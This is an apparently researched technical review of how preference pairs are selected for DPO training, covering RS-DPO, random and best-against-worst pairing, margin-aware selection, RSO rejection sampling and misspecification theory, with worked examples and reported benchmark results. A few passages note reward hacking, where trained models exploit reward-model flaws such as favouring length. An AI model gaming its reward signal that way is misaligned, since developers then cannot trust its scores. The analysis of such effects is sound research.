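Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, combined sampling and scoring with the DPO loss. Their algorithm treats each prompt as follows:

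1. Draw $k=16$ responses from the SFT model.
2. Score each response $y_i$ with a reward model to get $r_i$.
3. For every ordered pair, compute $\sigma\big((r_i-r_j)/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold $\eta$, keep the pair, with $y_i$ preferred to $y_j$.

DPO then trains on all the pairs kept. Step 4 amounts to a single cutoff on the reward gap:

$$r_i-r_j>\tau\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

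With $\tau=1$ and $\eta=0.85$, the cutoff is about 1.73. "RS" stands for rejection sampling, but the algorithm only rejects pairs with narrow gaps. The responses still come from the SFT model's distribution, whereas statistical rejection sampling would change that distribution.

### Choosing pairs from the scored responses

Suppose the base policy writes five responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them A 3.0, B 2.4, C 1.0, D 0.7 and E −0.6. The common pairing rules produce different preference pairs from these responses.

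| Rule | Pairs, preferred response first | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | One of the ten possible pairs | 1.8 |
| Best against random | A over B, C, D or E, with equal chances | 2.1 |
| Best against worst | A over E | 3.6 |
| Gap threshold, $\eta=0.85$, $\tau=1$ | A over C, A over D, A over E, B over E | 2.7 |
| Tournament (one possible draw) | A over B, C over D, A over C, A over E | 1.6 |

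Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves three pairs, and lowering it to 0.80 gives seven.

The argument for choosing pairs with wide score gaps is that their labels are more reliable. If the scores were true Bradley-Terry rewards, people would prefer A to E 97% of the time but C to D only 57% of the time. A developer who labels by score records both as outright wins, so the labels DPO trains on don't show that the second preference is nearly even.

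Selecting extremes also makes training push harder on them. Let $q$ be the share of base-policy responses that score below a given response. When the best of $k$ samples meets the worst, the first update pushes that response's log-probability up in proportion to

$$k\big[q^{k-1}-(1-q)^{k-1}\big].$$

A random pair is the case $k=2$. Using the best and worst of six responses instead of a random pair triples the push on the top-scoring response, from 2 to 6, but barely changes the push on a response at the 60th percentile. This helps if the top-scoring response is actually the best, but hurts if it came top because the reward model overrates something about it, such as its length.

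Khaki and colleagues compared these rules on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using one set of prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data (HH) and another from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. They evaluated the resulting models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten, and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 rates the model's answer above one from an older OpenAI model.

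| Training pairs | HH: MT-Bench | HH: AlpacaEval | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Dataset's original pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| Best against random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| Best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
| Gap threshold, $\eta=0.85$ | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.24 | 72.3% |

The WebGPT columns are the fairer test of sampling against reuse, because their reward model learned only from the human labels in the WebGPT dataset. The sampled pairs therefore got no benefit from extra human judgements, and they still did better on AlpacaEval under all three rules. But the test had only 300 questions, and each win rate has a standard error of more than 2.5 points.

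The choice of threshold calls for the same caution, because differences of two or three points between rules may be noise. In the HH experiments, setting $\eta=0.80$ with $\tau=1$ gives almost exactly the same cutoff as $\eta=0.85$ with $\tau=0.8$. The two settings kept 63,938 and 63,796 pairs, but their AlpacaEval win rates were 79.7% and 77.3%.

The threshold rule can keep several pairs per prompt, which may also have given it an advantage. To remove that advantage, Khaki and colleagues cut the number of pairs to the number of prompts, and their method still led on MT-Bench. *Tulu 3* (2024) also reports little benefit from extra pairs. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by drawing more combinations from the same four responses per prompt left average performance about the same, but adding new prompts helped.

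### When random pairs do better

Matrenok and colleagues found that pairs with a wide gap in reward are not always best for DPO. They sampled six responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and paired either the best with the worst or two at random. They call these samples "off-policy" because the policy moves away from them during training. The table gives the trained models' average ArmoRM scores on test prompts, with and without a correction for length.

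| Starting model and prompts | Before DPO | Best against worst | Random pair | Best against worst, length-corrected | Random pair, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.1519 | 0.1761 | 0.1804 | 0.1706 | 0.1716 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.1598 | 0.1820 | 0.1810 | 0.1777 | 0.1795 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.1293 | 0.1491 | 0.1485 | 0.1493 | 0.1489 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1349 | 0.1484 | 0.1458 | 0.1484 | 0.1449 |

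On the uncorrected score, random pairs beat best-against-worst pairs only for Llama on Magpie-Air. After the length correction, they were ahead for both models on that dataset, which suggests that the models trained on best-against-worst pairs there earned some of their reward by writing longer responses. The corrected differences are small, though, and Matrenok and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so random variation between runs could account for them. The safest reading is that random pairing is competitive with best-against-worst pairing. It also needs fewer samples, only two per prompt.

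Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that the reward gap is only half of what a developer should look at. A pair with a wide gap has little to teach if the model already separates the two responses by the same amount. They therefore rank pairs by

$$M_{AP}=|m_{\mathrm{RM}}|-|m_\theta|,$$

where $m_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's margin between the two responses and $m_\theta$ is the model's own implicit margin. In the example with five responses, suppose the model's implicit reward already separates A from E by 3.0, but A from D by only 0.4. The scores are then 0.6 for A over E and 1.9 for A over D, so the narrower pair is the more useful one.

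DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so it can't supply the second term. Huang and colleagues instead used the implicit reward of SimPO, a related method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

The absolute values guard against some labelling errors. In one pair, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. A signed difference would give this pair a score of 11.7 and put it near the top of the list. $M_{AP}$ gives it 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. But the formula also lowers the scores of pairs where the language model is confidently wrong and the reward model is right, which are the errors that most need correcting.

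In the main test, Huang and colleagues trained two models with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs sampled from the models themselves. This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, compared with training on a random 40%. It also beat selection by either margin alone. They prove, for a simplified policy, that always training on the pair with the largest error can more than halve the number of updates. In the proof, they recalculate the errors as the policy changes, but in the experiment they ranked the pairs once, before training.

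### Mixing in other models' responses

A developer can combine the base policy's samples with samples from other models. For Tülu 3, the developers took four responses to each prompt, had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and averaged the ratings. They used the top response as the preferred one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one. Most responses came from a pool of outside models, but for some prompts, one response in the pair came from Tülu's own SFT model.

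Those partly on-policy pairs make up about 7% of the final dataset for the eight-billion-parameter model (19,444 of 271,409 pairs). To test their value, the developers compared outside responses alone, pairs that always included one SFT response, and a blend in which every model contributed equally. Including the SFT model's responses improved average performance over outside responses alone. The choice of judge mattered less. When five language-model judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting DPO models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.

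Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, added the SFT model's own responses to UltraFeedback pairs and found that a small share of this on-policy data helped more when the preferred responses in those pairs were good. A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% with good preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

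The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the type of task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) treats on-policy and off-policy data as complementary, and reports evidence that on-policy data help mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers. The results of Pan and colleagues fit this only partly. When the preferred responses were good, making 10% of the data on-policy added 1.4 points on school mathematics but 4.9 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended conversation.

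The preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Tülu 3's successor from the same institute, contain none of the model's own responses. However, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) includes Tülu 3's data among five widely used open DPO datasets. The 19,444 pairs in that data with responses from Tülu's SFT model are off-policy for anyone training a different model.

### Where a single round falls short

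The base policy's samples become less representative of the current policy's responses from the first update. Suppose the five responses in the earlier example are the only possible ones, each with a probability of 20% under the base policy. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A 55%, B 30%, C 7%, D 6% and E 2%. When two responses sampled from the optimal policy differ, they are A and B 56% of the time and A and E only 3% of the time, compared with 10% for each pair under the base policy.

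By the end of training, the most useful comparison is between A and B. Best-against-worst pairing never includes it, the gap threshold discards it, and random pairing selects it one time in ten. No pairing rule can supply comparisons for habits that first appear during training. The reward model may also become less reliable on the kind of text the policy moves towards.

A weak base policy can also leave many prompts without a good response. If it produces one 1% of the time, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including a good response, and 64 samples have a 47% chance. When none of the samples is good, the pairs rank one poor response above another. The model can still learn something from these pairs, but they contain no example of a good response.

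Matrenok and colleagues' results illustrate the trade-off. The original Magpie-Air responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either one being trained. With DPO, Llama 8B scored 0.1903 on the original pairs and 0.1804 on the better set of its own samples. Mistral scored higher on its own samples, at 0.1820 against 0.1783 for the original pairs. When Mistral was fine-tuned on the preferred responses before DPO, the original pairs came out slightly ahead, at 0.1901 against 0.1891. ArmoRM labelled both kinds of pair, so these differences are not due to the labeller.

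On UltraFeedback, where many responses were worse than the starting models' own, sampling worked better for both models. Part of that advantage may come from the labels, because GPT-4 had judged the original pairs, while ArmoRM both labelled the new ones and graded the result. *Tulu 3* provides similar evidence with a different grader. Replacing UltraFeedback with the developers' own mix improved the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 3.3 points and the smaller model's by 1.8. The developers suspect that the larger model was already better than UltraFeedback's responses.

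## The case for rejection-sampled pairs closer to the optimal policy

Many pairs sampled from the base policy compare responses that the trained model will rarely write, and few compare responses it will write often. Liu and colleagues proposed Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) to correct this. RSO still draws responses from the base policy, but it keeps each one with a probability that rises with its reward-model score. With an accurate reward model and a large enough pool, the kept responses follow the distribution of the optimal policy, although nobody has trained that policy yet.

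### From old labels to new pairs

RSO treats each prompt as follows, with the settings that Liu and colleagues used:

1. Train a reward model on the existing human comparisons. It reads a prompt and two responses, and outputs the probability $\rho(x,y_1,y_2)$ that a judge would prefer the first.
2. Draw 64 responses from the base policy.
3. Pick a random base-policy sample $y_b$ as a baseline with a score of zero, and score every response by its log-odds of beating the baseline: $r(x,y)=\log\frac{\rho(x,y,y_b)}{1-\rho(x,y,y_b)}$.
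4. Go through the pool. For each response, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and keep the response if $u<\exp\big((r-r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the pool. Remove the kept responses, recompute $r_{\max}$ and repeat until there are eight.
5. Split the eight into four pairs and let the reward model choose the winner of each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with a DPO-style loss.

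The scoring in step 3 follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards. If the reward model fits Bradley-Terry exactly, changing the baseline would shift every score by the same amount and leave $r-r_{\max}$ unchanged.

This takes 67 reward-model comparisons per prompt, 63 to score the pool and four to label the pairs. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time, because each comparison outputs a single token and the comparisons can run in parallel across the dataset.

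### Why the acceptance rule works

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for drawing from a distribution $p$ when only draws from another distribution, $q$, are available. Choose a constant $M$ large enough that $Mq(y)\ge p(y)$ for every $y$, and keep each draw with probability $\frac{p(y)}{Mq(y)}$. The probability of drawing a particular $y$ and keeping it is then

$$q(y)\cdot\frac{p(y)}{M\,q(y)}=\frac{p(y)}{M}.$$

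Summing over all $y$ gives an overall acceptance rate of $1/M$. Dividing by that rate leaves $p(y)$, so the accepted samples follow the desired distribution.

In RSO, $q$ is the base policy and $p$ is the optimal policy for the reward model's scores. Their ratio is

$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and the smallest valid $M$ is the largest value this ratio takes, $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)/Z(x)$. The acceptance probability is therefore

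$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{M\,q(y\mid x)}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ cancels. Liu and colleagues implement the rule in a short Python function that keeps a candidate when $u$ is below this value and skips it otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses and $\beta=0.5$:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and kept | Share of kept responses |
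|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.074 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

Rejection sampling accepts about 22% of draws, so collecting eight responses takes about 36 draws on average. D is the most common response under the base policy but almost never appears among the accepted responses, while A goes from the rarest to the most common. Computing the optimal policy directly from its formula gives the same share for each response.

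### Best-of-N as a limiting case

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the filter favours high scores. At $\beta=5$, 79% of the draws in the example survive, and their shares (13%, 23%, 31% and 34%) are close to the base policy's. As $\beta$ grows further, the filter accepts everything and the pairs become ordinary base-policy samples. At $\beta=0.1$, A makes up 99% of the kept responses.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, each pass keeps only the highest-scoring response remaining in the pool, then removes it from the pool. Eight passes therefore return the top eight of the 64 responses. Keeping only one response is equivalent to best-of-N.

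Much of the literature uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N or its top-k version. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual recipe filters new responses with a reward model and fine-tunes on the best ones with the same loss as instruction tuning. This loss uses no rejected responses, whereas RSO forms preference pairs from the responses it keeps.

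The number of samples limits how far best-of-N can move from the base policy, although Liu and colleagues object that it has no regularisation. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also describes best-of-N as implicitly KL-regularised, but notes that developers have seen it exploit reward-model errors when $N$ is fairly large. RSO has the advantage that the developer can adjust the strength of selection without changing the size of the pool.

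Liu and colleagues tried $\beta=0$, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries of Reddit posts, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. They interpret $\beta$ as a measure of trust in the reward model, but they choose its value by validation results. Trusting the reward model too much doesn't readily explain why smaller values did worse, because the same reward model graded the policies, so a policy that exploited the model's errors should have scored well. Another possible reason is that the top eight of 64 responses are too similar in quality to make useful pairs.

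### What 64 candidates can deliver

The kept responses are guaranteed to follow the optimal policy only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, $r_{\max}$ is the best score in the pool, and any better response the base policy might have written is missing.

The algorithm also keeps distinct responses. Each time it removes the kept ones and recomputes the maximum, the remaining candidates become easier to accept. If the pool held A, B, C and D once each and the developer wanted all four, each would make up a quarter of the result regardless of its reward. The Python function also merges identical candidates at the start. In the example, this would reduce 64 draws to at most four entries and discard the fact that D was drawn more often than A. Long responses seldom repeat, so merging matters mainly for short answers.

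The function always accepts the top-scoring candidate, so it returns eight responses even when true rejection sampling would have returned none. Xiong and colleagues show how far the function can diverge from true rejection sampling. With $\beta=0.1$ and a typical sample scoring 1 below the best, the acceptance rate is about 0.00004, so eight acceptances would take roughly 176,000 draws. Given a pool of 64, the function would instead return close to the top eight. At Liu and colleagues' setting of $\beta=0.5$, the same reward gap gives an acceptance rate of 14%, and 64 draws would yield about nine acceptances.

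When $\beta$ is small, Xiong and colleagues propose moving towards the target in stages. They start with a large $\beta$, which lets many samples survive, and then lower it, drawing each stage's samples from the previous stage's distribution. In the example with an acceptance rate of 0.00004, using eleven stages would raise the rate to about 40% at each one.

The sampling settings shift the target too. Liu and colleagues drew their candidates at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The filter therefore reweights a sharper version of the base policy, while the loss compares the trained policy with the original base policy.

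### Two strengths of regularisation

Liu and colleagues use $\beta$ only for sampling and replace it in the loss with a separate coefficient, $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\gamma h_\theta)\big].$$

If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, this loss is lowest when $\gamma h_\theta$ equals the reward gap. The resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\gamma)$, which is the optimal policy for a KL penalty of $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 0.05, so they sampled pairs for the optimal policy at a penalty of 0.5 but trained towards the one at 0.05, which is much further from the base policy. In the four-response example, the first policy gives A a probability of 45% and the second gives it more than 99.9%.

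They also tried $\gamma=0.5$, which would have made the two policies the same, and $\gamma=0.005$, but the mismatched value of 0.05 worked best. The minimum of the loss is only a rough guide, since training stops before reaching it and the reward model's labels record every preference as an outright win. Still, the pairs that worked best did not come from the policy that the loss defines as optimal.

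### Maximum likelihood does not require these pairs

Liu and colleagues motivate RSO by claiming that the maximum likelihood estimator of the optimal policy requires labelled pairs sampled from that policy. They add that even human labels on samples from the base policy are "still not strictly MLE". Winata and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey, as does *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025).

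It would be true of density estimation, where the data are the responses themselves and a model learns from how often each one occurs. Estimating $\pi^*$ in that way does take samples from $\pi^*$. Preference data carry their information in the labels. If the pairs come from a distribution $\mu$, the log-likelihood of one labelled pair is

$$\log\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)+\log P_\theta(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),$$

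where the first term does not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. It drops out of the maximisation, leaving the DPO loss. Training on pairs from any source that does not itself depend on $\theta$ is therefore maximum likelihood, in the same way that logistic regression is maximum likelihood for any distribution of inputs. Liu and colleagues themselves describe DPO as a logistic regression.

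The source of the pairs affects whether the estimate is unique and how precise it is. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO loss has a unique optimum for every sampling distribution that gives each response some probability. That optimum is $\pi^*$ under the invariance conditions. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise treats DPO as predicting preferences on pairs from a common comparison distribution, which need not be the optimal policy.

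Coverage offers only limited support for the filter. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no direct signal to make a high-reward response more likely if no pair contains it. But the filter only discards candidates, so it can't add such a response. Drawing 64 responses instead of eight improves coverage, and the filter then determines which of them are used for DPO training.

### How pairs near the optimum could still help

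When labels are limited, the optimal policy can be a better source of pairs because it concentrates the comparisons on responses the final model will write. Suppose human judges label 1,000 pairs of different responses from the four-response example. About 57 pairs compare A with B if they come from the base policy, compared with about 461 if they come from the optimal policy.

Counting only those direct comparisons, the standard error of the estimated reward gap between A and B falls from 0.27 with base-policy pairs to 0.10 with optimal-policy pairs. At $\beta=0.5$, an error of that size would change the odds of A against B by a factor of 1.7 with base-policy pairs, but only 1.2 with optimal-policy pairs. The standard error of the gap between A and D rises from 0.29 to 0.46, because D now appears in few pairs. The gain in precision on A and B usually matters more than this loss, because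 the optimal policy produces A or B 78% of the time and D only 3% of the time.

RSO gets only part of this benefit, because its labels come from the reward model. Labelling the same pair again with that model adds no information about what people want. Better sampling can help the policy reproduce the reward model's labels on the responses that matter most, but the policy will also reproduce the errors in those labels.

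The choice of pairs could also affect how quickly DPO converges. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, trained with exact gradients. With uniformly sampled pairs, the error in the implicit reward gaps is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. Mixing in pairs that match a response likely to have a high reward with one likely to have a low reward made convergence quadratic, meaning that near the solution, the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

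The extra pairs help because the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap widens, so a given error produces a weaker correction when the gap is wide, and sampling wide-gap pairs more often compensates for this. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also finds faster convergence with large-margin pairs that are consistent with the current policy. RSO instead draws both responses from the high-reward end. In the four-response example, this filtering reduces the average gap between two different responses from 1.11 under the base policy to 0.74. The convergence results therefore support using rewards to choose pairs, but not drawing both responses from the optimal policy.

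Third, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network can't represent the reward exactly, the mix of pairs affects the final policy even with unlimited labels.

### What Liu and colleagues found

Liu and colleagues trained T5 models on Reddit summaries and on assistant dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They compared three sources of pairs: the original human comparisons, samples from the base policy, and RSO. For the logistic loss, the table gives win rates against the reference texts used for supervised fine-tuning.

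| Task and policy size | Judge | Original pairs | Base-policy samples | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million parameters | Training reward model | 84.4% | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| | Larger reward model | 76.1% | 78.1% | 82.2% |
| | PaLM 2-L | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Dialogue, 770 million parameters | Training reward model | 51.6% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| | Larger reward model | 36.1% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
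| | PaLM 2-L | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Summaries, 11 billion parameters | PaLM 2-L | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Dialogue, 11 billion parameters | PaLM 2-L | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

The training reward model is the weakest judge, because it was also used to filter the responses, label the pairs and choose which checkpoint of each model to report. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may make some of the same errors. PaLM 2-L, a general language model prompted with a few worked examples, is the most independent of the three.

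On dialogue, most of the improvement came before any rejection sampling. Training the smaller model on base-policy samples instead of the original pairs raised its PaLM 2-L win rate by 15.6 points, and rejection sampling added another 1.4. The larger gain is harder to interpret because the labels and prompts changed along with the responses.

On summaries, the improvement was smaller, at 4.1 points, and the filter accounted for 2.8 of them. With the 11-billion-parameter policy, the benefit of filtering fell to 0.3 points on summaries but rose to 3.5 on dialogue.

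Human raters gave stronger support. Liu and colleagues recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the three models' outputs, with three people judging each item. The table shows how often raters chose each model as best, with its average quality score out of five in brackets.

| Task and loss | Original pairs | Base-policy samples | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
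| Summaries, hinge | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue, logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue, hinge | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

RSO came first in all four comparisons. Unlike all the automatic judges, people preferred summaries from the model trained on the original pairs to those from the model trained on base-policy samples. The gap between the base-policy model's 10% and RSO's 48% is the best evidence for RSO's filter, because both models learned from pairs labelled by the same reward model on the same prompts. However, RSO also started from a larger pool of candidates.

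### Filtering or a larger pool?

Liu and colleagues ran another experiment on summaries that helps separate those two changes. They formed pairs either by matching each response once or by running a knockout tournament.

| Responses used | Matching | Pairs per prompt | Training reward model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 base-policy samples | Once | 4 | 88.6% | 68.5% |
| 8 base-policy samples | Tournament | 7 | 90.7% | 68.6% |
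| 64 base-policy samples | Once | 32 | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| 64 base-policy samples | Tournament | 63 | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 kept by RSO from 64 | Once | 4 | 92.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 kept by RSO from 64 | Tournament | 7 | 93.4% | 71.7% |

Adding more pairs barely helped by itself, since 64 samples paired once did about as well as eight. Running a tournament among all 64 raised the PaLM 2-L win rate to 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%, with no rejection sampling. In that tournament, 31 of the 63 pairs are between responses that have already won at least once, so the data lean towards high-scoring responses without following the optimal policy's distribution. Liu and colleagues report 68.5% for the first setting in this table but 69.0% for it in their main comparison, although the win rate under the training reward model is identical. The 0.8-point gap between RSO and the tournament is therefore weak evidence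 that RSO is better.

RSO has a practical advantage over the tournament. It trained the model on four pairs per prompt instead of 63, with almost the same number of reward-model comparisons. Human raters did not see outputs from the 64-response tournament, so it is unclear whether they would have judged them as good as RSO's.

RSO also outperformed fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring response. Judged by PaLM 2-L, RSO had win rates of 71.9% on summaries and 41.0% on dialogue, compared with 53.8% and 25.0% for fine-tuning.

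The choice of loss affected how much the policy exploited the reward model. With the original SLiC hinge loss, which leaves out the reference policy, RSO won 93.4% of summary comparisons according to the training reward model but only 69.3% according to PaLM 2-L. The logistic loss scored lower on the reward model and higher on PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the hinge loss's two scores to reward hacking.

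They also tested transfer to another task by starting from the Reddit summariser and its preference data and training policies to summarise news articles, without using any news summaries or preferences. With the logistic loss, PaLM 2-L win rates were 37.4% for the original pairs, 38.6% for base-policy samples and 39.7% for RSO. The reward model could therefore provide useful labels on unfamiliar prompts, but the filter again added only about one percentage point.

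### Later tests on newer models

Results on T5 models from a 2023 study are a narrow basis for choosing a method today, and later comparisons have been less favourable to RSO. Xiong and colleagues tested it on a three-billion-parameter LLaMA-type model with Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, in place of human judges, both to label the original pairs and to grade the results. The DPO baseline learned directly from UltraRM's labels, while RSO learned from a separate reward model, as it would in practice.

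| Method | UltraRM score, familiar prompts | UltraRM score, new prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |

RSO's advantage over DPO was small and came with longer responses, which UltraRM may score higher. In a GPT-4 comparison on 100 familiar prompts, RSO won 36, lost 30 and tied 34, a difference that chance could easily produce. The multi-step version did better, and its responses were no longer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reward model may generalise better than a policy trained on the same preferences, which would explain how its imperfect labels could produce better results than the original ones. The multi-step version's gain may come as much from repeated training as from more accurate rejection sampling.

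The most direct modern test is in *RainbowPO*, where Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) compared rejection sampling with a strong base-sampling baseline. For the baseline, they drew five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with ArmoRM and trained DPO on the best against the worst. They then added a version of RSO's filter and searched for its best temperature $\tau$.

Their filter replaces each reward with the response's percentile $P$ among all the candidates for that prompt, and accepts a response with probability $\exp\big((P-1)/\tau\big)$. The highest- and lowest-scoring of the accepted responses form the pair. With a large pool, the expected share accepted on the first pass is

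$$\int_0^1 e^{(P-1)/\tau}\,dP=\tau\big(1-e^{-1/\tau}\big).$$

At $\tau=0.2$, the acceptance rate is about 20% for every prompt, so it is no longer very low for prompts with widely spread rewards. But the accepted responses now follow the optimal policy for a reward equal to the percentile rather than for the original reward.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges. The table shows how much the filter changed the win rates, in percentage points. The second row uses a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length.

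| DPO baseline | GPT-4, length-corrected | GPT-4, uncorrected | Llama-3-70B, length-corrected | Llama-3-70B, uncorrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.99 | +0.21 | +1.08 | −1.94 | +0.09 |
| Length-normalised | −1.05 | −0.41 | −0.34 | −1.92 | −0.93 |

For standard DPO, the GPT-4 win rates had standard errors of about 0.8 points with the length correction and 1.5 without it, so none of the differences in win rate is clearly distinguishable from noise. Zhao, Winata and colleagues left rejection sampling out of their final method. In this test, the filter did not improve on pairing the best and worst base-policy samples, though the result does not rule out gains for weaker models or larger pools.

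*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* reports that its own training method, DoRA, generally outperformed RSO on Anthropic's data, with win rates of 46.5% to 56.0% and loss rates of 8.5% to 15.0%. This comparison does not measure what rejection sampling adds to ordinary DPO, because DoRA is a different training method that addresses mixed response sources and bias in synthetic data.

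*Ada-RS* (2026) adapts rejection sampling to another goal, teaching models when to reason at length. It draws equal numbers of responses with extended thinking on and off, scores them, and accepts or rejects whole pairs before DPO training. The filter selects comparisons that favour both correct answers and efficient reasoning, which is a looser aim than reproducing the optimal policy's distribution.

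## In theory, does the choice of pairs change what DPO learns?

Under the conditions set out earlier, DPO reaches the same optimum from any source of pairs. Real training breaks most of those conditions to some degree. A language model can't set the probability of each response separately, most responses appear in no pair, people's preferences may not come from a single reward, and training stops early. Each of these problems makes the source of the pairs matter, though they don't all favour the same source.

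### When the policy cannot express the true reward

A policy's implicit reward assigns a number to every possible response, and all those numbers depend on the same network parameters. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are about 16 billion possible responses of just two tokens. A network with eight billion parameters can't adjust the implicit reward of each one independently. The true reward will therefore usually lie outside the set of rewards that the network can express, which statisticians call misspecification.

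*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* works out where DPO ends up in that case. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, let $p^*_{ij}$ be the true probability that judges prefer $i$, and let $p_{ij}(r)$ be the probability that a reward $r$ predicts. With accurate preference rates, the minimum of the DPO loss is

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{i,j}n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big),$$

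where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the policy class can express. DPO projects the true reward onto this set, and the pair counts determine which errors matter most. If the true reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, every term can be zero and the counts have no effect. Otherwise DPO has to trade one error against another, and it fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones.

The earlier example, with responses A, B and C and rewards of 2, 3 and 1, shows how severe this problem can be. The base policy is again uniform, but the policy now has a single parameter $\theta$, which gives the three responses logits of $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. Their probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the policy can make B more likely only by making A less likely. The implicit reward gap is $\beta\theta$ between A and C, $2\beta\theta$ between A and B, and $-\beta\theta$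 between B and C. The true gaps are 1, −1 and 2, so matching all three would require $\beta\theta$ to be 1, −0.5 and −2 at once.

Which value DPO chooses depends on the data. The table gives the outcome for $\beta=10$, with unlimited labels and exact minimisation.

| Pairs in the data | $\beta\theta$ | Probability of B | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
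| Only A with C | 1 | 30.1% | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Only B with C | −2 | 40.2% | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Only A with B | −0.5 | 35.0% | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 34.8% | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.53 | 35.1% | 2.02 | 2.01 |

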